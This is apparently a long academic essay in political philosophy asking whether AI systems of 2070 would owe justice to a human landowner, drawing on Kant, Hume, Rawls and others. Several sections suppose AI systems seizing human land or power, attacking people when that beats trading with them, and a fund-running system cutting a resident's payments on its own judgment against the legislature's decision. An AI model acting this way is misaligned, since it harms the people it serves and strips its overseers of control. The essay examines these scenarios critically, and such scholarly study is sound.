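It is unclear what a provisional right protects. Anna Stilz, whose book *Liberal Loyalty* defends a duty to obey legitimate states on Kantian grounds, argues that citizens can respect one another's freedom only through a state that defines and enforces their rights. Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, report that she distinguishes two schools of interpretation, one that treats property rights acquired before common law as binding and one that doesn't. Kant's text contains evidence for both.

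Ripstein comes close to the second view. He holds that a provisional right only allows someone to keep others away from a thing while she physically has it. Kant sometimes seems to think provisional rights are stronger than this. He insists that provisional acquisition is real acquisition, and he condemns colonists who took land from peoples in the Americas, southern Africa and Australia by force or deceptive purchase. He rejects the excuse that they would make better use of the land, because it lets a good end justify any means. An AI system that took Ana's plot because it could grow three times as much there would be making the same excuse.

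Slenzok and Trzcionka think the idea is incoherent. They argue that if nobody has an enforceable duty to respect provisional ownership, then in Hohfeld's terms nobody has a claim, so there is no ownership yet. They conclude that the need to protect ownership can't be the reason people must found a state.

Their first point seems right about Ripstein's version, in which a provisional right is much weaker than ownership. The second doesn't follow so easily, because Kant's first step is only that ownership must be possible. If it is possible only under common law, people have a reason to create such law whether or not anyone owns anything yet. Capps and Rivers (2024) stress in *The Postulate of Public Right* that Kant presents the duty as a postulate, which for him is a principle that reason requires people to act on although theory can't prove it. So a critic who doesn't accept that ownership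 must be possible won't accept the rest.

Suppose the legal order collapses in 2070. If provisional rights bind others, the systems have to leave Ana's plot alone while she is away, at least for the time being. If such rights don't bind others, the systems may plow the plot as long as they don't push her off it. On either reading, the systems would have to help restore a common legal order. Wendt's duty to respect existing practices doesn't require that. Rawls's duty to build just institutions does, but only when this takes little sacrifice, while Kant states his duty without that limit.

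### Whether property needs a state

In *Against Kantian Statism*, Christmas (2021) argues that people can have property without a state, because social conventions can make clear enough who owns what. He also argues that the problems of one-sided claims and missing assurance arise only because property boundaries are unclear, so a convention that settles the boundaries also solves those problems. If he is right, nobody has an unconditional natural duty to found a state and obey it.

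One can imagine that in 2070 several registries, run by different AI systems in places with no common government, all honor the same open record of titles. Ana could sell her land, borrow against it, and expect strangers to recognize it as hers. In practice she might be safer than under many states.

Ripstein would accept all of that but deny that the arrangement gives Ana a conclusive right. He holds that assurance is a separate problem, since people who agree perfectly about who owns what can still lack a guarantee that others will hold back. He also thinks that members of a voluntary scheme may leave it when their aims change. The dispute is over whether the duty to leave Ana's land alone needs authority behind it or only a rule that is clear and widely followed. Someone who cares mainly about whether Ana keeps her land will find Christmas's position attractive. It helps Ana less if one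 of the registries withdraws, because she then has to explain why it is not permitted to do so.

In a later paper, *Property, Authority, and Unavoidable Unilateralism*, Christmas turns the third step against Kant. A common authority can't establish itself, so somebody has to take the first steps toward one without everyone's authorization. Kantians therefore have to accept a one-sided act, just as Locke's followers do when someone first claims land.

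A Kantian can answer that if I force you into a legal order, you get secure rights on the same terms as mine, whereas if I fence you out of a field, you get nothing in return. This difference is real, but it concerns the results of the acts rather than who authorized them, so the answer concedes a good part of Christmas's point.

The answer also creates a risk for Ana, because if the order of 2035 had broken down, AI systems could claim the same permission to found a new one without asking her, as long as it secured her rights on the same terms as everyone else's. Kant even tells subjects to obey whatever legislative power exists, regardless of how it arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that no political philosopher today would accept such an unqualified duty. Kant's argument for common law doesn't obviously need that duty, because a ruler who makes laws only for his own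 benefit isn't acting in everyone's name.

### What common law gives Ana

Public right is the strongest support for Ana's title. While the legal order lasts, its law also binds systems built after 2035, because it is in force now and was made in everyone's name. But her title is also subject to that law, which will not always favor her.

Kant describes a man who buys a horse at a public market, follows all the rules, and then learns that the seller had stolen it. By natural reasoning alone, the first owner would keep his horse. A court gives it to the buyer and leaves the first owner with a claim against the seller, because otherwise every buyer would have to trace a horse's ownership back without end. If a thief fooled the registry and sold Ana's plot to an honest buyer, a law based on this principle would leave her with a claim to money instead of the land.

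Legislators can also change the law. Kant denies that any group can hold land for all time on fixed terms. He thinks the state may take back the estates of knights and the lands of the church once the public no longer believes in the purposes they served, provided it compensates the people who lose by it. By that reasoning, a promise in 2035 that titles would last forever couldn't bind a legislature in 2070, but Ana could expect compensation.

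Ana's payment is less secure than her title. Kant discusses a servant whose wages are due at the end of the year, in a coinage that has lost value in the meantime. If he receives the agreed number of coins, he has no legal claim to more, because the contract didn't specify the coins' value and a judge has no definite basis for awarding more. He can appeal only to equity, which Kant calls "a dumb goddess". Ana's $20,000 is also a fixed sum. With inflation at 3 percent a year, the fund could pay her in full in 2070 with money that would buy only about what $7,100 bought in 2035.

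Kant says that the state may tax people who have means to supply the most basic needs of those who can't support themselves. He prefers paying for this out of current taxes, so that each age supports its own poor, because he fears that permanent funds will make poverty profitable for the lazy. Like the duty to help people in peril, this would protect Ana only if she were destitute, and Kant's worry about permanent funds counts somewhat against setting one up at all. It is controversial whether even this limited provision follows from Kant's principles. Davies (2020), in *Kant on welfare*, examines and rejects five Kantian defenses of public welfare.

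Kant's principles support her vote better than his application of them does. He holds that only the united will of the people may make law, since people can't wrong themselves by what they decide for themselves. But he gives the vote only to "active" citizens, who don't depend on another person for their living. He excludes servants, apprentices and all women, requiring only that the law let passive citizens work their way up to active status. Dependence on the state doesn't disqualify anyone. So if Ana lived on her payment, she could pass this test when the legislature ran the fund and fail it when one of the firms did. Few people today would accept such a rule, and it is hard to reconcile with the equality that Kant includes in the innate right.

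### Which agents can owe these duties

This assumes that an AI system can have duties. Kant's principles don't exclude an AI system merely because it isn't human. Fasoro, in *‘True dignity’ and ‘respect-worthiness’*, quotes the *Groundwork*'s claim that autonomy is the ground of the dignity "of human nature and of every rational nature". Duties of public right have further conditions. *The Moral Foundation of Right* describes them as holding among embodied persons who set their own ends and live on a finite surface, where they can't avoid one another.

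An AI system could meet the conditions about place, since its servers stand on land and its tractors draw on the same water as Ana's. Kant says that if the earth were an endless plain, people could have spread out so far that they never had to form a community. Systems that moved to another planet and had no dealings with Ana would likewise have no duty to share a legal order with her, though they would still owe her respect if they ever met. Systems that run her land registry do have dealings with her, so they can't claim this exemption.

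The system must also be the right kind of agent, which is a harder condition to meet. A thermostat keeps Ana's house warm but doesn't owe her heat. To owe her something, an agent must be able to act on reasons, that is, to consider what a rule requires, see why it matters, and decide accordingly. It must also recognize her as a person with aims of her own, not merely as a database entry. Kant adds that we can hold a wrongdoer responsible only if he acted freely, on a principle he had adopted, because nobody is at fault for events that merely follow mechanical laws.

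Behavior gives some evidence of these abilities. Suppose an operator orders the registry system to backdate a transfer, and none of its instructions mention backdating. A system that only matched cases against a list might comply, but a human clerk with a conscience would see that someone was about to lose her home by fraud. If a system noticed this too, explained it, and did the same for a resident missing from its records, comparing it to a thermostat would be harder.

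Training could produce all of this without any understanding, but the fact that an agent was trained is little evidence that it lacks understanding. Parents also train children to be honest, and nobody concludes that adults owe no honesty. What matters is what the agent can do now, including whether it could see that something it had been trained to do was wrong. Kant's condition of freedom is harder to apply. He says that theory can't prove that freedom is even possible, and that we infer it only from our awareness of the moral law. If so, no outside test could show that a machine was free, or that Ana's neighbor was. *Artificial Persons* requires less, because it takes a commitment to justice to depend on how reliable the disposition is.

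If the registry system doesn't qualify, and honors titles only because its developers trained it to, then it owes Ana nothing. It would no more wrong her by erasing her title than a flood would. But Kant holds that legal rights require only outward conformity. I respect your freedom in law as long as I don't violate it, even if I am indifferent to it or wish in my heart to infringe it. A system with no grasp of justice could therefore do everything that Ana's title requires. A system without attitudes can't really respect anyone, but its developers can still build it to hear Ana's complaints, explain its rulings, and refrain from mocking her.

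The duty then falls on people. Kant holds that anyone who acts on a principle that would make it impossible for me to own things wrongs me. Engineers who installed a registry system in 2069 that ignored titles would wrong Ana in this way, although they had promised her nothing. The duty helps her only while people control the systems. If nobody did, the systems might go on honoring her title for centuries, but if they stopped, nobody would be failing in a duty to her.

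If the system does qualify, Kant's equality applies to it. Nobody may bind a person to more than she can bind them to in return, so if the system owed Ana respect, she would owe it respect too. Kant also denies that a person can sign herself over to a master without limit, because she would then no longer be a person who could make contracts. So even a voluntary agreement couldn't make the system a servant with duties to the residents but no rights against them. Laws the residents made for themselves alone would be one-sided toward the system, so by Kant's third step those laws couldn't give it a new duty to respect Ana's title.

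A Kantian could soften this result by treating some systems as passive citizens. A system that works under an operator's orders isn't independent in Kant's sense, so the law might protect it without giving it a vote, and the residents' legislature could still act in its name. But Kant requires that passive citizens be able to become active ones, so on his terms the residents could keep such systems out of the electorate for a time but couldn't exclude them permanently by law.

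## Whether justice binds the strong toward the weak

Kant's duties hold between a strong agent and a weak one just as they do between equals. But other philosophers have held that people accept rules of justice because each of them can help or harm the others, so the rules don't apply between parties of very unequal power. If that is right, the AI systems of 2070 may be so much stronger than Ana that they owe her no justice, and the duties that Rawls and Waldron describe don't apply to her case.

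### Hume's weak creatures

The best-known version of this view is in section 3 of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where Hume argues that justice, by which he mainly means respect for property, exists only because it is useful. He changes one feature of human life at a time and asks whether property rules would still have a purpose. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would call anything "mine". If people cared about their neighbors as much as about themselves, they wouldn't need to mark the boundaries between their fields. At the other extreme, nobody thinks it a crime to seize whatever will keep you alive after a shipwreck, whoever owned it. Property rules are useful in the ordinary case between these extremes, where goods are limited but work can produce more, and where people favor themselves but can see the advantage of fair dealing.

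Hume then imagines a species of creatures living among us who can reason but are too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoke them. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing that we had to respect: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". He reasons that a rule against taking things from them would be useless, since doing so would never cause us any trouble.

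Ana could live quite well if the systems treated her gently. They might feed her, house her and even pay her $20,000 a year. But they could move her to an equally pleasant plot whenever they wanted hers, and she would have no more ground for complaint than a well-kept horse moved to another field. The rules of her former society gave her the land, but on Hume's account those rules lose their force when they stop being useful, as they do in the shipwreck.

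Rawls adopts part of this picture. He calls the conditions that make justice possible and necessary the circumstances of justice, and he praises Hume's account of them. His own list includes moderate scarcity, conflicting aims, and people whose physical and mental powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. David Gauthier goes further. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from the limits that self-interested people would rationally accept if others accepted them too. Gauthier concedes that such a morality leaves out animals and people with the most severe disabilities from birth. But he doesn't require the parties to have equal powers. They can also cooperate if their powers complement each other, so a much weaker party has a place if it can offer something the stronger one wants.

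### How people could end up in the creatures' place

Thomas Hobbes observed that the weakest man is strong enough to kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Even a tyrant has to sleep, and he needs other people to grow his food. These facts have kept humans roughly equal in Hume's sense, despite their differences in strength and cleverness. They might not apply to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at practically every mental task. If copies of the registry system run in forty data centers, cutting the power to one will hardly affect it.

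Ana's usual ways of making her resentment felt all depend on someone needing her or answering to her. She could refuse to work, but machines may do her job better. She could sue, but AI systems run the courts. She could vote for a legislature that would shut the systems down, but the order would have to pass through power stations that they also run. The objection then takes three steps:

1. An agent owes justice only to those who can make it worthwhile, by helping the agent or by resisting it.
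2. By 2070, people can neither help nor resist the AI systems.
3. So the systems owe people gentle treatment at most.

Hume's condition is strict, since the creatures he describes can't resist even under the greatest provocation. People today are far from that position, because they own the computers on which AI runs. The second step therefore describes a possible future, and people may not be able to tell when it has arrived.

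### Whether power is the right test

Hume's examples make his principle hard to accept. He compares the weak creatures to animals, and then to the peoples of the Americas. He writes that the great superiority of Europeans tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same position toward "Indians" and to throw off all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. His wording suggests that he thought the Europeans were mistaken, but on his principle their mistake was about how much stronger they were. If the gap in power had been as wide as they imagined, they would have done no injustice by taking the land. He also mentions countries where women can own nothing, and adds that women can usually break up the men's confederacy by their address and charms. That makes a woman's property depend on her influence over men.

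Some scholars think this reading is unfair to Hume. Hope (2010) argues in *The Circumstances of Justice* that Hume doesn't build a conception of justice as mutual advantage into the circumstances of justice. *Hume and Vanderschraaf* points out discontinuities between the *Enquiry* and Hume's earlier *Treatise*, and takes his theory of justice from the *Treatise*. These arguments bear on whether the objection should be attributed to Hume, but Ana needs an answer to it either way.

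The political philosopher Brian Barry addressed this question by comparing three competing models of justice (Wolff 1996). In justice as mutual advantage, the just terms are those that self-interested parties would agree to, given what each can do to the others. In justice as impartiality, they are the terms that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone were looking for terms that all could accept. In justice as reciprocity, which falls between the two, people want to do their fair share, but only toward those whose cooperation benefits them.

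Barry's main complaint about mutual advantage concerns the non-agreement point, his term for what each party gets if they fail to agree. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 127*, he held that unequal positions necessarily corrupt any justice of this kind. Suppose that Ana and an AI system both want the water under her plot. Without a deal, the system pumps all of it and her crops die. A deal that leaves her one bucket a day is better for her than no deal, and it might save the system some trouble. Under a mutual-advantage theory, that deal is just, even though its terms reflect only Ana's helplessness. Rawls also rejects this way of thinking, despite his list of the circumstances of justice, and says that giving to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice.

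Barry thought justice as reciprocity was no better than justice as mutual advantage, because reciprocity combines a fair-minded motive with an unfair standard. Someone who sincerely wants to be fair has no reason to limit her fairness to people who are useful to her.

Allen Buchanan made a related point in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). A reciprocity theory gives rights to those who can contribute to a cooperative scheme, but who can contribute depends on the scheme. A man who can't read may be a full contributor in a farming village and nearly useless in an office. The choice of scheme can therefore be unjust to the people it leaves without a role. In 2070, AI systems may be making that choice. They could design an economy with no place for human work and then cite Ana's uselessness as the reason they owe her nothing. Buchanan concludes that people have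 basic rights because of what they are, including their needs, and not because of their power to help or harm.

Social contract theories imagine roughly equal parties who choose principles for their mutual advantage. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that these theories confuse who chooses the principles with whom the principles protect. A person with a severe mental disability may be unable to take part in the choice, but that is no reason to ignore her claims. Likewise, if AI systems come to write the rules that people live under, the rules would still have to serve people, even if only the AI systems were competent to write them. Taylor (2014), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, similarly rejects the standard accounts in Hobbes, Hume and Rawls because they exclude people.

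Defenders of justice as mutual advantage can reply that their theory may protect the weak. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that the theory can't protect them from the objection that it doesn't guarantee their protection. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has answered the first by showing that such protection is possible, but the paper concedes that mutual-advantage theorists can't guarantee it.

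The protection might arise among AI systems out of self-interest, but their interests don't require them to extend it to Ana. The systems of 2070 will presumably face stronger systems in 2080. If every generation honors the holdings of weaker agents, each can hope for the same treatment from the next, and a system that seizes Ana's land weakens a practice it may soon need. But the systems could get the same protection from a practice that covers only weaker AI systems.

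Critics of mutual advantage can fairly say that Ana's claim to justice shouldn't depend on such luck. Their opponents can fairly ask why a powerful agent should care about impartial terms. The central disagreement is whether what the agent owes Ana is a separate question from what the agent would lose by ignoring her. Most people treat these questions as separate in ordinary life. A nurse who steals from a patient in a coma wrongs him even though he will never find out, and his inability to stop her makes the wrong worse.

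### If nobody knew who was human

Rawls derived the duty to comply with just institutions from what parties would choose without knowing their own places in society. But he assumed the parties know that the circumstances of justice hold, including rough equality, so his argument doesn't yet cover 2070. Suppose instead the parties know that some of them are AI systems with nearly all the power and others are residents like Ana, but not which they are.

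The duty seems to survive. If the strong must comply with just institutions, a party that turns out to be a system gives up perhaps 2 percent of its resources for the residents' payments, on the figures used earlier, but if the strong may ignore institutions they don't need, a party that turns out to be a resident can lose her land, income and vote. Rawls thinks the parties should attend mainly to the worst that could happen to them, so they would require the strong to comply. The change also fixes the weak point in his argument from assurance, because a party that might turn out to be a resident certainly needs the systems' cooperation.

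Parties who weighed outcomes by their probability might be less sure. AI systems could greatly outnumber people, so suppose there are 990 million systems and ten million residents. A party then has a 1 percent chance of being a resident who gets $20,000 and a 99 percent chance of being a system that pays about $202, so the expected gain and loss are both about $200. The party would accept this bet if a dollar did more for a resident than for a system, and refuse it if a dollar did less. Rawls denies that the parties can rely on such probabilities. If they could, the payment would depend on the kind of calculation Ana hoped a duty would rule out.

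Rawls adds that the parties can't sincerely agree to principles they would be unable to keep once they learned their position. He expects that growing up under just institutions will give people a sense of justice strong enough for them to keep the principles. An AI system that needs nothing from people may have no such upbringing, and whether it could keep the agreement depends largely on how its developers trained it.

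The harder difficulty is who takes part in the choice. By putting people and AI systems behind the same veil, we assume that each has claims on the other, which is what Hume's principle denies. If only the systems took part, they would choose rules for systems. So a fair-minded system can use the thought experiment to work out what fairness to Ana requires, but the experiment can't convince a system that doesn't see why it should be fair to her. Barry also distrusted the veil, but his objection was to using it to find out what impartiality requires. Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), a review of his *Justice as Impartiality*, says he preferred to ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject as the basis for an informed and unforced agreement.

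Rawls's argument for including people like Ana is that everyone with at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of their own good is owed equal justice, however far they exceed that minimum. He compares this to points inside a circle, none of which is more inside than another. If an AI system reasoned about justice a thousand times better than Ana, both would be inside the circle, and the system would be owed no more than she is.

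But someone has to set the minimum, and an AI system could propose one just above the human level. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman (2026) raises the legal form of this worry. Lawyers usually ask whether to recognize AI systems as persons, but he thinks the question may eventually become whether such systems will recognize us. The best reply is that a system proposing a higher minimum would have to explain why the higher level matters. Ana can understand a rule, follow it even when doing so disadvantages her, and grasp that she has been wronged. If those abilities are what make someone a proper subject of justice, she remains one even if a system is better at them.

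### Whether superior minds would respect us

Livingston and Risse (2019), in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, ask what superintelligent machines and humans would owe each other, drawing on Hume and Kant. If Hume is right that reason alone doesn't settle what to value, a superintelligent machine could have any goals, including ones in which people have no place. If Kant is right that morality follows from reason, a better reasoner should see its duties more clearly than we do.

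Livingston and Risse explain Kant's basic principle as a generalization test, which rules out acts that would become impossible if everybody did them. Stealing fails because there would be no property if everybody stole. But the test may not protect Ana's land even from a system that reasons well, because the system could adopt the narrower rule "take from humans, but never from other AI systems". If every system followed that rule, property among systems would survive. A Kantian would answer that the rule still uses humans as mere means. That is a good answer, but it relies on the respect owed to every person and not on the test alone.

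In an earlier article on which the two draw, Risse considers a more hopeful idea from T. M. Scanlon, who thinks morality involves responding appropriately to what is valuable. A superintelligence might find human minds remarkable and respect them for that reason. Risse notes that animals have remarkable abilities too, and that people have seldom respected animals for that.

In *Artificial Intelligence: The Shylock Syndrome* (2016), David Lawrence, César Palacios-González and John Harris also question whether we can safely assume that we would have the same reasons to respect AI as we have to respect one another, and that AI would have similar reasons to respect us. That assumption seems natural for newly discovered persons, such as intelligent aliens, but artificial persons might differ so radically from us that we couldn't live together peacefully in one place.

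The subtitle refers to Shylock's speech in *The Merchant of Venice*, which argues that Jews and Christians alike bleed, laugh and die. An AI person might do none of these, so the appeal to shared weaknesses wouldn't apply to it. The speech ends with a threat, "if you wrong us, shall we not revenge?", that an AI system might have no cause to fear. Hume's creatures are likewise too weak to make anyone feel their resentment. If only a shared kind of body or the threat of revenge gives one person reason to respect another, people can give a superintelligence little reason to respect them. Kant's argument doesn't depend on either, but his duty to enter a common legal order assumes that people who share a territory *can* live together under law. If Lawrence and his colleagues are right, people and AI persons might be unable to.

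### A duty without a motive

Even if the replies to Hume succeed and the systems of 2070 owe Ana justice, it wouldn't follow that they would treat her justly. A duty still binds someone who violates it, as the duty not to steal binds a burglar.

Kai Nielsen uses this distinction to argue that impartiality and mutual advantage aren't rival theories. Impartiality describes what justice has come to mean, which is equal consideration of everyone's legitimate interests. Mutual advantage explains only when being just is in our interest. *Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* argues instead that the two are incompatible and that Barry's position is the better one. They do conflict if both are accounts of what justice requires. On Nielsen's reading, even if Gauthier is right about why strong agents are often fair to one another, Ana could still be wronged by a system that had no such reason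 to be fair to her.

Some philosophers doubt that duties can be so cleanly separated from motives. Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about. On this view, a system with no concern for people, and no goal that fairness would serve, would have no reason to honor Ana's title. We could call it dangerous or cruel, but not irrational. Kantians reply that anyone who can act on reasons can be moved by seeing what she owes. Even if they are right, someone who can be moved this way may still not be, as human conduct often shows.

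The gap matters most if the systems are strong enough to do as they like, because nobody else can then give them a motive. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of an online supplement to a book about superhuman AI, argues that AI systems could agree to respect one another's property without agreeing to respect ours. Their need for property rules among themselves therefore might not protect people. The essay also argues that there may not be several systems of similar ability, because one might win out or several might merge or build a common successor.

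AI systems wouldn't distrust each other for robbing humans, just as we don't conclude that a farmer is a thief when he takes eggs from his hen. According to the essay, humans never respected the property rights of dodos, and until fairly recently they often ignored those of people from other cultures. AI systems may also have ways of trusting each other that people can't use, such as inspecting one another's minds for honesty. In that case, Ana couldn't join the agreement even if the systems invited her.

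The essay then describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property, let them make all the big decisions, and require humans to obey. Almost anyone would predict that the humans would end up with the power, though nobody could predict when or how the revolution would happen.

This is persuasive about a city whose humans have no particular interest in mice. But people train the first advanced AI systems, so they have some influence over what those systems and their successors want, and mice have no such influence over people. If everyone in the city had grown up wanting the mice to do well, the laws might last a long time. The analogy also treats the owners as unable to argue, since hens and dodos can't explain why they are being wronged. Chesterman recalls that the law once treated enslaved people, women and indigenous peoples as property or dependants, and that they gained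 recognition through moral and political struggle. Their arguments mattered, but they could also organize, refuse and sometimes fight, so their history doesn't show what arguments alone would achieve.

A valid duty, then, protects Ana mainly through agents who are already disposed to care about it. It gives the engineers of 2069 a reason to build systems with that disposition, and it gives those systems a reason to include her when they decide whom to treat fairly. The duty also applies to a system without the disposition, but it doesn't motivate that system to act.

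### Resting safety on trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property, and sue those who injure them, as corporations already can. These rights would protect people by making it more profitable for AI systems to trade with us than to attack us. That motive doesn't require AI systems to care about people.

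Salib and Goldstein begin with present law, under which AI companies own their systems and may switch off or reprogram any system whose goals don't match the company's. This gives such a system a reason to resist. They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, just as Rawls's two prisoners both confess.

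A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there would be no courts left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for some computing power, and either side could sue if the other didn't deliver. In the model, each such trade earns each side 3, while attacking could gain it 5,000. But the parties can attack only once and can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

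Peace is still not guaranteed, because if one side expects the other to attack, its best choice is to attack as well. So each side needs assurance about the other, as Rawls's citizens do. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help provide this assurance by showing that humans intend to keep trading.

They also point to evidence from human affairs. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general idea, but in neither case could one side have replaced everything it got from the other.

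The model's result also depends on how long trade lasts. Suppose that after every trade there is one chance in 1,000 that the AI system will permanently stop needing people. It can then expect 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than the 5,000 it would gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein say that their numbers are illustrative, and larger gains from each trade would change the result. Still, the example shows that the prospect of a distant end to trade can make attacking the better choice long before trade ends.

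Much therefore depends on whether people will still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely mainly on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task while giving up less valuable work than someone else would. They imagine Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. In the same way, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if its robots did the job better, to save its chips for more valuable work.

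Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade would not always give AI systems a reason to cooperate with humans. If the systems were short of energy, which people also need to live, hiring people would use up what the systems wanted most. They would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. An AI system that could attack with little loss to itself and did not need human work would also have no reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think a system would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. But Hume's principle applies at the same point, because his creatures have nothing to trade and no way to resist. Trade and justice as mutual advantage would therefore fail together.

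Short of that point, relative power still determines how much people can keep. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any settlement that gives them more than 40 percent. Suppose instead that war would destroy only 1 percent and the AI systems would win 99 times in 100. The systems can expect 98.01 percent from fighting, so the most they would let people keep is 1.99 percent, apart from any gains from trade. In the earlier example, the residents' payments alone came to 2 percent.

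Ana's land title is the best protected of her entitlements under this approach. AI systems that owned property would benefit from working registries and courts, and if they traded with landowners, they would have a reason to let the same institutions protect her.

Ana's payment is much less secure, because she gives nothing in return. Salib and Goldstein argue that people couldn't credibly promise AI systems a right not to be shut down, because such a right benefits one side only by making the other worse off, and the stronger side will be tempted to withdraw it. The same reasoning applies, with the roles reversed, to a payment that the systems fund and she merely receives.

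Ana might lose her vote first. Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies and non-citizens often have secure property without a vote, because a country that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefit of dealing with them. In a society run by AI systems, Ana could similarly keep her land without a vote, as long as someone wanted to trade with her.

Chesterman thinks states could take the first step and give AI systems legal personality, but shouldn't yet, because companies could use the systems to escape blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, even if the car owned nothing. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly addresses this worry, since their systems would own property and could lose it. They would also withdraw legal protection from any system that used its wealth to increase its power to harm people.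 In Ana's world, though, AI systems run the courts that would have to enforce this condition.

Even if all this worked, it would protect people in proportion to what they had to offer. If Ana were ninety, ill, and without land or savings, no system would gain by trading with her. Nussbaum's and Buchanan's arguments were meant for people in her position, and so was the duty that doesn't depend on what they can give in return.

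## Who decides whether human institutions are just

A system that doesn't care about justice is an obvious threat to Ana, but one that cares a great deal about it could also stop her payment.

### A fairer distribution

Suppose the system that runs the payment fund in 2070 reviews the settlement and concludes that it could be fairer. The fund pays $20,000 a year to each of ten million residents, regardless of need. With the same $200 billion, it could pay $40,000 to the poorer half and nothing to the rest. The system thinks this would be fairer, and it can cite Rawls, who wanted inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Ana owns land and lives comfortably, so the system sends her a letter explaining its reasons and stops paying her.

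If the system had promised to pay her, its opinion about fairness would hardly matter. Someone who promises a friend $100 has to know what she promised and when the money is due. She doesn't have to ask whether anyone else deserves it more, which is largely why people want promises. The natural duty of justice, however, covers only institutions that are just or nearly just, so an agent with no other reason to support an institution has to ask whether it qualifies.

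The contrast isn't absolute. A promise to help with a robbery isn't binding, and an emergency can excuse someone from a minor promise. But such doubts are occasional, whereas an agent that owes support only to just institutions can at any time question whether an institution is just. Suppose the system reviews the fund once a year, with a 2 percent chance each time of wrongly concluding that the payments are too unjust to support. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly stops Ana's payment at least once in thirty-five years is about 51 percent.

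Rawls's tolerance for moderately unjust laws helps Ana, since a flat payment is hardly a grave injustice. But someone still has to decide how much injustice is too much. In his discussion of civil disobedience, Rawls says each citizen must decide for herself. She has to appeal to shared principles of justice, not her own interests, and no court or legislature can take the responsibility from her. For Rawls, the final court of appeal is the electorate as a whole.

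That answer suits citizens who have little power individually. If one resident decides that the payments are unfair, she can argue her case or withhold her taxes, but the payments continue unless she persuades other people. If the fund system reaches the same conclusion, the payments stop whether or not anyone else agrees.

A duty to promote justice may also leave an agent free to choose how to do it. Frank calls this the Content Problem in *Against Normative Consent*. He imagines neighbors who each agree to lend the others one garden tool a month. Each neighbor must lend something, but nobody has a right to borrow a particular neighbor's hedge trimmer at ten on Saturday. Similarly, a duty to support a just distribution requires the fund system to support some just scheme, which might be its own.

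Frank mainly criticizes David Estlund's idea of normative consent. Estlund argues that if someone ought to agree to an arrangement but refuses, her refusal can be void, and she is bound as if she had agreed. This would help Ana, because the fund system could then owe her the payment as though it had accepted the settlement. Frank replies that if the system already has a duty to pay Ana $20,000, its consent would add nothing. If it has only a general duty to support a just distribution, it could meet that duty by consenting to a different scheme.

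Defenders of the natural duty have an answer to the Content Problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out. Justice often permits several sets of rules, and the state settles which set applies by enacting it. Treating people justly then means following the enacted rules. The system's formula might also be just, but residents don't live under it. This is a good reply to a system that merely prefers another scheme, but not to one that thinks flat payments are unjust.

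### Whether the better judge has authority

Ana needs the fund system to treat the legislature's decision as settling the matter. Most philosophers agree that a legitimate authority gives people content-independent reasons to follow its decisions, whatever their merits. Joseph Raz adds that these reasons are preemptive, meaning they replace some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on. A manager's order to do a task displaces the employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, though it might not displace his objection that the task is dangerous. Likewise, the legislature's decision would displace the system's opinion about which formula is better.

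Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, denied that anyone could legitimately have such authority. He thought every rational person has a duty to act on her own moral assessment of each case, so she must not do something merely because someone told her to. The fund system that stopped Ana's payment acted as Wolff recommends.

Raz answered with the normal justification thesis. Someone normally has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following her directives than by following your own view of those reasons. For example, people already have reason to contribute a fair share to the common good. A tax office can work out that share better than most of them can, so they do better by paying what it asks. Raz accepts that, on this view, the state may have authority over one person and not another, or on one subject and not another.

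Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), narrows the test to duties of justice. You are subject to someone's authority if following their directions would make you more likely to do what justice requires of you. Suppose a cyclist lies injured in the road, and a doctor tells a passer-by to hold the cyclist's head still. The passer-by has a duty to help, and he will do it better by following the doctor than by guessing, so he has to follow her even though he never agreed to. If the doctor told him to eat less salt, he could ignore her, because he doesn't owe it to anyone to eat healthily.

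Quong's test is a problem for Ana if the fund system is a better judge of justice than the legislature. Under that test, the legislature has no authority over the system if the system would distribute the money more justly by following its own view. The system also has authority over the residents if they would do more of what justice requires by following it. Ana would then have to accept the loss of her payment, as the passer-by accepts the doctor's instructions, and legislators might have to vote as the system directed.

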